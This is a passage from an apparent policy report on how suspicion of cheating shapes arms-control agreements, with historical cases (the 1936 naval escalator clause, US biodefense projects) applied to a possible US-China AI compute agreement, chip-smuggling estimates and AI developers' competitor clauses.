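In October the administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). In mid-November Floyd still spoke of a return to testing as a danger to prevent, and told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that it worried him when states considered one (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were then rehearsing the inspections that the treaty does not yet permit. As far as is publicly known, the United States had set off no nuclear explosion by early December.

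China's explanation for the charge is that Washington wanted a pretext for testing, but thirteen months without a U.S. test is some evidence against this. Opposition in Congress or the risk that other countries would test too may also have deterred the administration, so its restraint does not show whether it believes the charge.

### How a known extremist can raise the danger

Baliga and Sjöström show in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* that an accuser can sometimes manipulate a government even when everyone knows what he wants. They start from their earlier model, in which fear of a few hawks can lead ordinary governments to arm, and add an extremist in Aren who always wants Aren to arm and Boria to stay unarmed. Both governments know this. He has no information about Boria, but unlike Boria he knows how costly Aren's leader finds weapons. He can only make a public statement before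 the two governments choose whether to arm.

The extremist's statement matters because he makes it only in certain circumstances. If Aren's leader is a hawk, she will arm anyway. If she finds weapons very costly, nothing he says will make her arm. In both cases a provocation would only put Boria on guard, so he keeps quiet. He speaks when the leader is a moderate who would stay unarmed in calm times but would arm if she expected Boria to. Boria's government knows this, so when it hears him, it expects Aren to arm, and it arms as well unless it is a dove. Aren's leader expects this and arms out of fear, even though the extremist has not persuaded anyone that Boria was already dangerous.

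The extremist's silence also makes Boria somewhat more likely to arm, even though nobody has provoked it. When Boria hears nothing, it can rule out that Aren's leader is one of these moderates, who would probably have stayed unarmed without the extremist. A larger share of the remaining possible leaders will arm.

In the earlier example with μ at 1, d at 6 and costs spread evenly up to 10, each government arms if its cost is below 2. After a provocation, Boria arms if its cost is below 6, which has a 60 percent chance, so Aren arms if its cost is below 1 + 0.6 × 5, or 4. After silence, the cutoffs are about 2.3 for Boria and 2.2 for Aren. The extremist therefore speaks when Aren's cost is between 2.2 and 4, about 18 percent of the time. The overall effect is large:

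| | Without the extremist | With the extremist |
|---|---|---|
| Aren arms | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Boria arms | 20 percent | 30 percent |
| Neither arms | 64 percent | 46 percent |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of government in both countries would be better off without him. Even Aren's hawks are worse off with him, because they face an armed rival more often.

The two governments could agree to ignore the extremist, and the basic model has an equilibrium in which they do. But if each expects the other to react, an appeal for calm is no more convincing than any other promise of peace. Leaders who fail to respond may also look weak to voters. Baliga and Sjöström mention Carter, who lost the presidency in 1980 partly because of his handling of the hostage crisis in Iran. If the political reward for responding is large enough and some further conditions hold, ignoring the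 extremist is no longer an equilibrium.

Their examples are Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in 2000 and attacks on India by militants whom Pakistani intelligence sponsored. Neither involved an arms treaty. The model fits a senator's televised accusation better than a secret briefing, because the provocation works through the rival's reaction. It also requires an extremist who knows his leader's mind. One who guesses may frighten Boria into arming while Aren stays unarmed, the outcome he least wants. Having extremists in both countries is not necessarily worse than having one, because what each reveals about his own leader can make the other's provocations less effective.

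### Telling opportunism from warranted alarm

Krasnoyarsk and the Russian missile show that a treaty's opponents can be right about cheating. People who distrust a treaty may look harder for violations than people whose careers depend on it. If governments dismissed every charge from the treaty's opponents, a rival could cheat most safely when its most attentive critics disliked the treaty. An accuser's motives don't disprove a charge, but they do affect how much weight it deserves before anyone has checked it.

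Suppose Aren thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Boria is cheating. An opponent of the treaty would accuse Boria 90 percent of the time if it were guilty and 60 percent of the time if it were innocent. By Bayes' rule, his accusation should raise Aren's estimate only to 39 percent. A supporter of the treaty would accuse Boria 50 percent of the time if it were guilty and 5 percent of the time if it were innocent, so his accusation should raise the estimate to 81 percent. This is why it mattered that the Obama administration, which did not want to leave the INF treaty, was the first to publicly accuse Russia of breaking it. Agreement from other governments counts for more if they rely on their own intelligence rather than the accuser's.

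A warranted charge of cheating can usually be disproved if it is false. The Reagan administration, for example, named a radar whose position and direction anyone with satellite pictures could check. An investigator can't test a claim that the rival always cheats, or could be cheating somewhere, because there is nothing specific to look for.

After the dispute over the size of Soviet tests, American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet test site, and the Senate later approved the treaty. An accuser who rejects such measurements, or who demands a new one each time an old demand is met, is probably objecting to something other than the monitoring. Refusing a particular inspection plan is weaker evidence of another motive, because inspections can expose a country's own secrets.

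The remedy should be at least somewhat related to the violation. The United States left the INF treaty after years of failed talks, which freed it to build the kind of missile that Russia had built. When it left the Iran deal because of work done before 2004, it removed limits that Iran was obeying. This is only a rough guide, since a government may reasonably respond to a violation by pressuring the violator elsewhere.

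The charge against China meets some of these standards but not others. It comes from an administration that had already threatened to test, and no other government had confirmed it when PISM examined it. But it gives a date and a time, and experts have proposed ways to investigate similar charges. VCDNP (2026), a research center in Vienna, suggests that the nuclear powers consult each other about activities at their former test sites to help clarify allegations. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, says that independent groups proposed such measures in 2005 and that some governments dismissed them as premature. Site visits now could not easily settle what happened in June 2020, but they could make it harder to hide a future test or to make a false accusation.

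## Open responses to suspected cheating: escalation clauses, withdrawal and defensive research

A government that suspects its rival of cheating can respond without breaking the treaty itself. It can ask the rival to explain, use a clause that relaxes the treaty's limits, withdraw openly, or prepare its defenses with research that the treaty allows.

### Four alternatives to cheating

A consultative body is a standing committee where the parties to a treaty question each other about compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972 to handle disputes over their first missile limits. The following year, American satellites photographed new Soviet silos that looked as if they might hold forbidden missiles. Soviet delegates replied that the silos were launch-control posts. As more intelligence arrived, American analysts came to agree, and Washington dropped the matter in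 1977. The suspicion was false, and it led to little more than some years of meetings. When the Americans later raised the Krasnoyarsk radar, which did violate a treaty, they got only denials.

An escalation clause, or escalator clause, lets a party exceed a limit in defined circumstances while the rest of the treaty stays in force. A withdrawal clause lets it leave the treaty. Most nuclear arms treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests", so it doesn't have to prove that anyone cheated. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three.

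Hedging means preparing for the rival's possible cheating while still complying with the treaty. If Aren suspects that Boria has nerve gas, it can develop masks and antidotes.

| Aren's response | What Boria is likely to infer | Cost if Boria was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the matter in a consultative body | Aren has doubts but still wants the treaty | Delay and some ill will |
| Invokes an escalation clause | Aren wants to match what it fears | Both may build up to a higher limit |
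| Withdraws | Aren intends to arm | The treaty and its inspections may end |
| Hedges with permitted research | Aren is afraid, or is hiding a weapons program | Money, and perhaps new suspicion in Boria |

A good open response can raise the level of suspicion at which cheating becomes attractive. With the original payoffs, Aren prefers cheating to complying once its suspicion passes 25 percent. Suppose Aren can also comply while stocking masks and antidotes. It then gets 9 if Boria is honest (down from 10, because the supplies cost money) and −2 if Boria is cheating (up from −10). This option is Aren's best choice when its suspicion is between about 11 and 43 percent. But if the supplies don't work and Aren still gets −10 when Boria cheats, buying them is never the best choice.

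### The naval escalator clause of 1936

Britain, France and the United States signed a naval treaty with an escalator clause in London on March 25, 1936. Japan had already given notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty of 1922, and it had walked out of the London conference. It wanted equal limits on the total size of the largest navies. The new treaty limited only individual ships, and the chief American delegate, Davis (1936), called the lack of limits on total size regrettable but unavoidable. From 1937 Japan was free to build battleships of any size and to keep them secret.

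The treaty, which the naval history site NavWeaps reproduces as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937. Japan refused to accept it, so the limit rose. According to Navy General Board, another naval history site, even authoritative books confuse this change with the later increase in tonnage, which was not automatic.

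A party that wanted to exceed the tonnage limit had to use Article 25, which applied if a state outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. The party had to notify the others of exactly how far it meant to depart from the limits and why. All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, each party could depart as far as it thought its security required, unless they had agreed otherwise.

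Article 25 did not cover a party that cheated. According to the Navy General Board, accusing a party of cheating meant alleging a violation of international law, which required solid evidence that governments did not have. Escalating without an accusation was less provocative. In 1936 Japan had used a similar clause in an earlier treaty to keep more submarines, and the State Department did not question its right to do so.

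### Japan's silence

By early 1938 there were many reports that Japan was building oversized battleships. On February 5 the three governments asked Tokyo for assurances. They warned in their note, quoted by the online archive ibiblio, that the reports "must be deemed to be authentic" unless Japan denied them. Two days later the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that without such assurances the three would "resume their liberty of action", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8* (1938).

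In a report held by Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, a Japanese spokesman said that if Japan disclosed its naval plans, it would in effect bind itself to limits it had rejected, and if it didn't, others would use its silence as a pretext to expand. On February 12, Japan refused the request to disclose them. According to *DETAILS REFUSED*, also in Papers Past, Japan objected that the request implied it was violating treaties it had not signed, and it saw no logic in treating silence as proof. It added that a country with a smaller navy could not risk revealing its plans.

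The Japanese ambassador in London then asked privately what assurances would be enough. Johnson, the American chargé, reported the British answer in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. Japan would have to state that it was not building ships outside the limits and had no present intention of doing so, give maximum tonnages and gun calibers, and promise to warn the others if its plans changed. It could have similar information in return, and nobody would need to publish the figures. The British were not hopeful, and the exchange produced no agreement.

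The three governments had little proof. The French had been unable to establish that Japan was building such ships. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), a telegram of March 8 that President Franklin Roosevelt approved, Secretary of State Cordell Hull admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence". He thought Japan's refusal to answer affected American security, whatever Japan was building, so he preferred to act under Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances. But that article let a party depart from its announced building program for the year and did not mention the size limits.

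Hull gave way on which treaty article to invoke. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed saying that Japan's refusal left the three governments no choice but to accept the reports. The British note invoking the clause, which the press published on April 1, made the same argument, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. France declined to exceed the limit unless another European power did.

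Japan's refusal was weaker evidence than the notes implied, because Japan had long had a policy of keeping its naval plans secret. Suppose the reports alone justified a 60 percent suspicion that Japan was building oversized ships, and Japan would have refused to answer 95 percent of the time if it was and 80 percent of the time if it wasn't. The refusal should have raised the suspicion only to 64 percent.

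The reports were correct, however. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937. Britain and the United States expected ships of at least 43,000 tons, but the *Yamato* displaced well over 60,000. Japan was no longer bound by any limit, so neither the build-up that prompted the use of the escalator clause nor Japan's secrecy about it was cheating.

### A higher ceiling

Invoking the clause did not end the limits. In April the American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the British thought any reasonable ceiling, even a high one, was better than none. The French feared that no ceiling would encourage other European navies to build. According to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, Washington had first wanted complete freedom but agreed to a limit largely because of the British arguments.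 Hull said 45,000 tons was the lowest figure he could accept.

On June 30 the three governments signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. Germany signed a similar one with Britain the same day. Hansard records that Britain also said it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being. One reason was that its home dockyards could not take a ship as wide as its designers expected a 45,000-ton battleship to be.

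The clause therefore gave the worried governments a legal way to respond that, unlike secret cheating, came with advance notice and a new limit. But suspicion of Japan wasn't the only reason for bigger American ships. The US Navy was already worried that its new 35,000-ton battleships would be too slow, and its early sketches for a faster class started at about 49,000 tons. The navy then built its *Iowa* class to the new limit. If the reports had been false, the escalation would have cost a great deal and might have driven Japan to build the ships its rivals feared. Japanese naval officers said in April that larger foreign battleships would force them to enlarge their own, though by then the *Yamato* had been under construction for five months. War broke out in Europe 14 months after the protocol, so nobody learned whether the new limit would have lasted.

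### When defensive research looks like a weapons program

A government that uses an escalation clause must announce what it is doing, but it doesn't have to announce defensive research unless a treaty requires it. Such research can closely resemble work on weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention allows states to keep germs for protective purposes in suitable types and quantities. A state can hardly test a vaccine without the disease, or judge how to protect a city without knowing how an attack would spread.

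In September 2001 *The New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects. The CIA had built copies of a small Soviet germ bomb and tested them without live germs, because it feared that such bombs were for sale abroad. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had used it to make harmless bacteria. Military intelligence planned to recreate a genetically modified Russian anthrax strain and test whether the American vaccine worked against it. Two of these projects responded to work by Soviet or Russian scientists, whose secret weapons program had shown that the danger was real.

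The legal dispute was mostly about the bomb. The convention's exception for protective work applies to germs and toxins, but a separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for defense. Critics concluded that a state may not build a germ bomb for any reason. The government's defenders replied that a test model without a fuse or live germs, made to study a threat, was not designed for hostile purposes. Officials in the Clinton administration, which began the work, had disagreed about it.

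The secrecy did more damage than the legal ambiguity. Since the late 1980s the convention's members have exchanged yearly declarations to reduce suspicion, and since the early 1990s these have covered biodefense programs. The United States had left the three projects out of its declarations. Less than two months before the disclosure, it had also rejected a draft agreement that would have added visits to laboratories. A foreign intelligence service that discovered a hidden germ factory and a model bomb would have had good reason to suspect a weapons program, and American officials would probably have suspected the same if they had found them in Iran.

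No public evidence shows that these projects led another state to break the convention, and Russia had already been accusing the United States for decades. But the disclosure gave honest states a reason to doubt the United States, and dishonest states could use it as an excuse. The United States could have reduced the risk by declaring the projects and their purpose while keeping secret the technical results, which might have helped someone build a weapon.

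### Competitor clauses in AI safety policies

Two leading AI developers have made parts of their voluntary safety policies depend on what their rivals do. These policies are not treaties, so a rival that releases a dangerous model is not cheating. But the clauses pose the same problem as Article 25, because they let a party relax its own limits in response to an outsider's actions.

In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its safeguards. If another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Axios' *OpenAI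 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using it in September to classify its Astra model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, places the burden of proof differently. For models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the company promises to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It promises the same when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, neither promise applies. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell, but says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

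Some of Anthropic's protections do not depend on what competitors do, including those against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research organization GovAI, notes that some of the company's earlier unconditional promises have become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

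Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. One objection to such clauses is that they reward suspicion, because a developer that wants to move faster gains from believing the worst about its competitors and judges the evidence itself. If each developer has a similar clause, one careless release could loosen the safeguards of all of them. OpenAI's conditions partly meet this objection because they require a release, which outsiders can see, rather than a rumor about a rival's secret model. The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's promises, since doubt alone is enough to keep them from applying. However, a company that made an unconditional promise might quietly drop it under pressure, while an open exception at least lets outsiders see when the company uses it.

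### What a compute agreement could borrow

An escalation clause in a compute agreement would have to cover suspected cheating by members, which Article 25 did not. It might require a government to name a specific site, chip shipment or training run, and to show any evidence it could not publish to a small technical panel. If the clause required too much proof, a frightened government might ignore it and cheat. A graduated standard could help. Modest evidence would entitle a government to an explanation or an inspection, and only stronger evidence would let it exceed a limit. A refusal to answer could justify an inspection without counting as proof of guilt.

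The waiting period would have to suit the technology. Three months was short for a battleship, which took years to build. A large training run can finish in months, so the same delay could let a cheater complete one before anyone was allowed to respond. A compute agreement might need to limit consultation to weeks, and perhaps freeze work at the disputed data center in the meantime.

In 1938 the parties negotiated the higher ceiling only after they had invoked the clause. A compute agreement could set the higher limit in advance, so that a false alarm would not remove all limits. It could also make the higher limit expire unless the accuser renewed its case. But a developer could not easily undo a training run completed under the higher limit, because it can copy the finished model and its engineers remember what they learned. A more reversible response would let the worried party install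 extra chips under inspection and keep them switched off. If the suspicion proved false, inspectors could watch the party remove the chips. Even this could frighten an honest rival, because a government with a large reserve could race ahead quickly if it switched the chips on. The agreement would therefore have to limit the reserve as well.

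## What the United States and China believe about each other's AI programs

If the United States and China signed a compute agreement, each government would at first have little besides its existing suspicions to judge how likely the other was to be running a covert project.

American and Chinese officials have beliefs about what the other country wants from AI, how strong its chips and models are, and what it hides. These beliefs affect one another. An American official who thinks China wants to dominate the world through AI will expect it to hide data centers, unless he also thinks it has too few chips to fill them.

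### What the two governments say

*A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), a September Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that President Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins". AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips, but also that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. Both statements can be true, since a country with weaker chips can still train a model that finds flaws in software.

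The American government also accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. One method, called distillation, is to ask a rival's model a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers. Distillation may break a company's terms of use, but it breaks no treaty. Under a compute agreement, an official who believes the accusation would have less reason to infer a hidden data center from a surprisingly strong Chinese model, because distillation could also explain the model's strength.

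Beijing replies that Washington is suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". It is also wary of American safety proposals. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. China's Foreign Ministry responded by warning of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's remarks "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

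The newspaper had a point. Amodei had written that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales, and that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. A Chinese official could see this as a sincere safety proposal, an attempt to keep China behind, or both.

Chinese suspicions of hidden activity concern American companies as well as the government. At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua University, said that the American companies' lack of transparency made people nervous. These companies do have stronger models than the ones they sell, at least for a time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is testing an unreleased model or keeping it for its own use or the government's.

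Some ties between American companies and security agencies are publicly documented. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies, and Chinese officials have cited his disclosures ever since. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, had a back door that would let someone track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia said the chip had no back door.

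Even an announced contract may lead a suspicious analyst to wonder what the Pentagon has not announced. Americans draw a similar inference from China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

These statements don't show how strongly either government suspects the other. An American official who wants tighter chip controls has reason to make China sound dangerous, and a Chinese official who wants the controls lifted has reason to call them containment. Neither government has published anything like an estimate of q.

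### Counting the smuggled chips

The best-documented American suspicion is that China has far more AI chips than it bought legally. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved them there through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity, and the top of the range would be more than half.

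Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch estimated the total using evidence from both points.

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| From chips that went missing outside China | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

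Epoch's researchers made the first estimate by adding up cases from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went.

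Epoch then reduced the total because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It also raised the total to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed, and this second adjustment matters most. Suppose the listed chips that reached China were equivalent to 130,000 H100s. If investigators notice a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch's central guess, the true total is 520,000. If they notice 10 percent, it is 1.3 million, and if they notice 80 percent, it is about 160,000. Epoch's guess rests partly on how often the authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to how often they notice chip smuggling.

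For its estimate from inside China, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch assumed that each might sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

The two estimates roughly agree, which is some reassurance, but they are not fully independent because a few cases appear in both. Two other groups have published similar totals. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure, and Epoch used the Center's method for its dealer estimate, so an error in the Center's work could affect all three.

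The smugglers broke American law, not a treaty, and selling the chips inside China isn't illegal there. But the estimate shows how many chips outsiders can lose track of. Epoch's low and high figures differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. In about a month, a thousand H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP of training, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow for a single model.

The smuggled chips would also complicate a treaty that required China to declare its computing capacity. A complete declaration would list hundreds of thousands of chips that American law bars from China, and their owners might fear that Washington would use the list to find their suppliers. The Chinese government may not know where all the chips are, because many went through small dealers. A declaration that omitted them could look like cheating even if the government had reported everything it knew.

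### Chips that China rents abroad

Epoch counted only chips that physically entered China. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch published its estimate in April. The Commerce Department restricted this on November 16, and Bessent said that "remote access has been curtailed". By November 24, the United States had also added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, according to a headline in the Chinese financial publication Caixin.

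Renting a data center in Malaysia was lawful for a Chinese company in the spring but might require American permission by the winter. American officials see the rented chips as a gap in the controls, while Chinese officials are likely to see the new rule as further proof that Washington wants to hold China back whatever Chinese companies do. A compute agreement would have to specify whether such chips counted toward the total of the country that housed them or the country that used them. Otherwise, each government could accuse the other of hiding computing power that both knew about.

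Chinese buyers are also turning away from American chips they could buy legally. Bessent said they had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under license, because China is trying to build its own supply. Buying domestic chips makes China less dependent on a supplier it distrusts. A growing share of its chips will also never appear in Nvidia's sales records, which will make them harder for the United States to count.

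### The dialogue of September 2026

China National Radio (2026) reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on AI between the two governments in September. It was part of a round of trade talks, led by officials whose main business was tariffs.

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", agreed to hold the next exchange by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same, except that it puts the next exchange "in November" and uses "AI" where the White House uses "super intelligence".

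Neither text limits chips, data centers or training runs, or provides for declarations or inspections. Even the incident channel was only an outline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue") describes what Chinese negotiators hoped to add. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to Chinese state media. People involved in the talks told it that there was too little time in September and that the details would wait for November. The account wanted the two sides to agree on which risks count as major and which model behavior counts as a serious loss of control, and to set deadlines for reporting incidents and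 consequences for governments that failed to report them.

Bessent's published aims were more modest. In a speech on November 10, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough for governing AI, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

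Whether the November exchange took place depends on whether the presidents' own meeting counts. The Korea Times took the fact sheet to mean their next meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI, and Bessent named their agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions among the trip's main achievements. They also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for relations between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But the two governments are not publicly known to have held a separate session of the dialogue by early December. In a Caixin opinion article on November 24, Abiri (2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

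The incident channel could still reduce suspicion a little if the two governments used it. A government that reports that one of its models has escaped control admits that it has such a model and that its safeguards failed. That admission is damaging, so the other side would learn more from it than from a promise of good conduct. If the channel went unused, each government would learn very little, because it couldn't tell whether its rival was hiding accidents or had not had any.

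### Is either state running a secret race?

People in both countries often claim that the other is racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and hiding its progress. The race itself is public. Trump talks about it often. China announced in 2017 that it meant to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and the Chinese company DeepSeek says it wants to build AI as capable as people. The public evidence that either government also has a hidden project is weak.

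The smuggled chips are the most suggestive evidence on the Chinese side, but they are about what one would expect from ordinary companies that could not buy enough chips legally. Dealers told reporters about orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time. One broker's $120 million order, for a maker of electrical appliances, was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the machines had been properly installed.

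A secret state project could buy through the same dealers, so the smuggling doesn't rule one out, but it is weak evidence either way. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has such a project. If large-scale smuggling was 95 percent likely with a project and 90 percent likely without one, learning about the smuggling should raise the analyst's estimate only to 10.5 percent.

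The size of China's chip supply is some evidence against a hidden Chinese lead. Epoch's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, including smuggled chips. If Beijing had secretly gathered all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents into one project, it would have had about as much computing capacity as xAI, one of several leading American developers. China could have made up some of the difference with better algorithms.

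Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download. That fits poorly with a national policy of hiding progress, though a state could publish some models and keep others secret.

A Chinese analyst looking for a secret American AI project would find many public proposals for a large one. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program to develop AI as capable as people, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs. A year later, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Comparisons to a secret program are unfortunate for a government that wants to reassure a rival, but the recommendation and the order were both published.

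The strongest American AI work known to outsiders is done by private companies, which keep much of it confidential for commercial reasons. Because the government can buy from these companies, it would gain less from a hidden laboratory of its own. A Chinese official might reply that this makes the distinction between private and state laboratories meaningless, because a private laboratory with a Pentagon contract and an unreleased model could serve the same purpose as a secret state one.

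The public evidence gives each country good reason to think the other wants to win the AI race, but much less reason to think it has a hidden national program. Intelligence agencies may know more than the public does, but even they could miss a small enough project.

### The argument that China will not stop

Trump has resisted calls for stronger AI regulation by arguing that it could let China overtake the United States. In September he told reporters that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A shorter version of the argument is that there is no point in America slowing down because China will not.

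It is reasonable to object to slowing down alone, because if China continued, the United States would be in the position of a state that complies with a treaty while its rival does not. But a compute agreement would bind both countries, so an objection to it requires the further claim that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and then cheat. American officials have offered little public evidence for that claim. China's competitive behavior now is weak evidence for it, because a country that would gladly accept a limit on both sides might still race when there is none.

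China's calls for cooperation are weak evidence too, because a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader. Cui Tiankai, the former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defense conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, but he might have said so whether his government planned to keep an agreement or break it.

Some people who use the argument also oppose limits for other reasons, as Edward Teller did when he warned of secret Soviet nuclear tests. A company may want to avoid regulation, and an official may want the United States to lead whatever China does. One way to tell whether distrust of China explains their opposition is to ask what evidence of Chinese restraint they would accept. Amodei, who also fears a Chinese lead, names China's cooperation as a condition for slowing down worldwide. Someone who would reject an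 agreement even with inspectors in every large Chinese data center is defending American leadership for reasons that have little to do with Chinese conduct.

Chinese officials can make the same argument. An official who wants to move faster can quote Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation and conclude that America will not stop. When American politicians say that China can't be trusted to slow down, they also give Chinese officials a reason to believe that the United States doesn't intend to slow down either.

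## What suspicion does to penalties in an AI compute agreement

Governments that doubt each other could try to preserve a compute agreement by threatening to punish cheaters. This approach, called penalty-based deterrence, aims to make the expected punishment larger than the expected gain from cheating. It is suited to deterring a government that would cheat to gain an advantage. But a government that cheats because it thinks its rival has already cheated may expect nobody to carry out the threat.

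### Adding a penalty to the payoffs

Suppose Aren and Boria sign a compute agreement under which a state caught running a covert project suffers a penalty, L. Inspectors catch a cheater with probability h, so cheating on an honest rival now brings Aren T − hL instead of T. If Boria has cheated too, Aren may suffer only part of the penalty. Let r be that part, from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (all of it). With q again standing for Aren's suspicion, Aren complies only if

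(1 − q)(R − T + hL) + q(S − P + rhL) > 0

The first term covers the case in which Boria is honest. By complying, Aren gives up the gain from cheating, T − R, but avoids an expected penalty of hL. The second term covers the case in which Boria is cheating. By complying, Aren then loses P − S and avoids an expected penalty of only rhL.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers are illustrative. Suppose R is 10, T is 14, P is 2 and S is −10. Without a penalty, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If h is 80 percent and L is 12.5, the expected penalty is 10. Cheating on an honest Boria then brings Aren 4 rather than 14, and Aren is in an assurance game.

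| T | S | L | Highest tolerable suspicion if the penalty survives (r = 1) | If it does not (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −10 | 12.5 | 75 percent | 33 percent |
| 14 | −100 | 12.5 | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| 14 | −100 | 125 | 98 percent | 48 percent |
| 100 | −10 | 12.5 | Aren always cheats | Aren always cheats |
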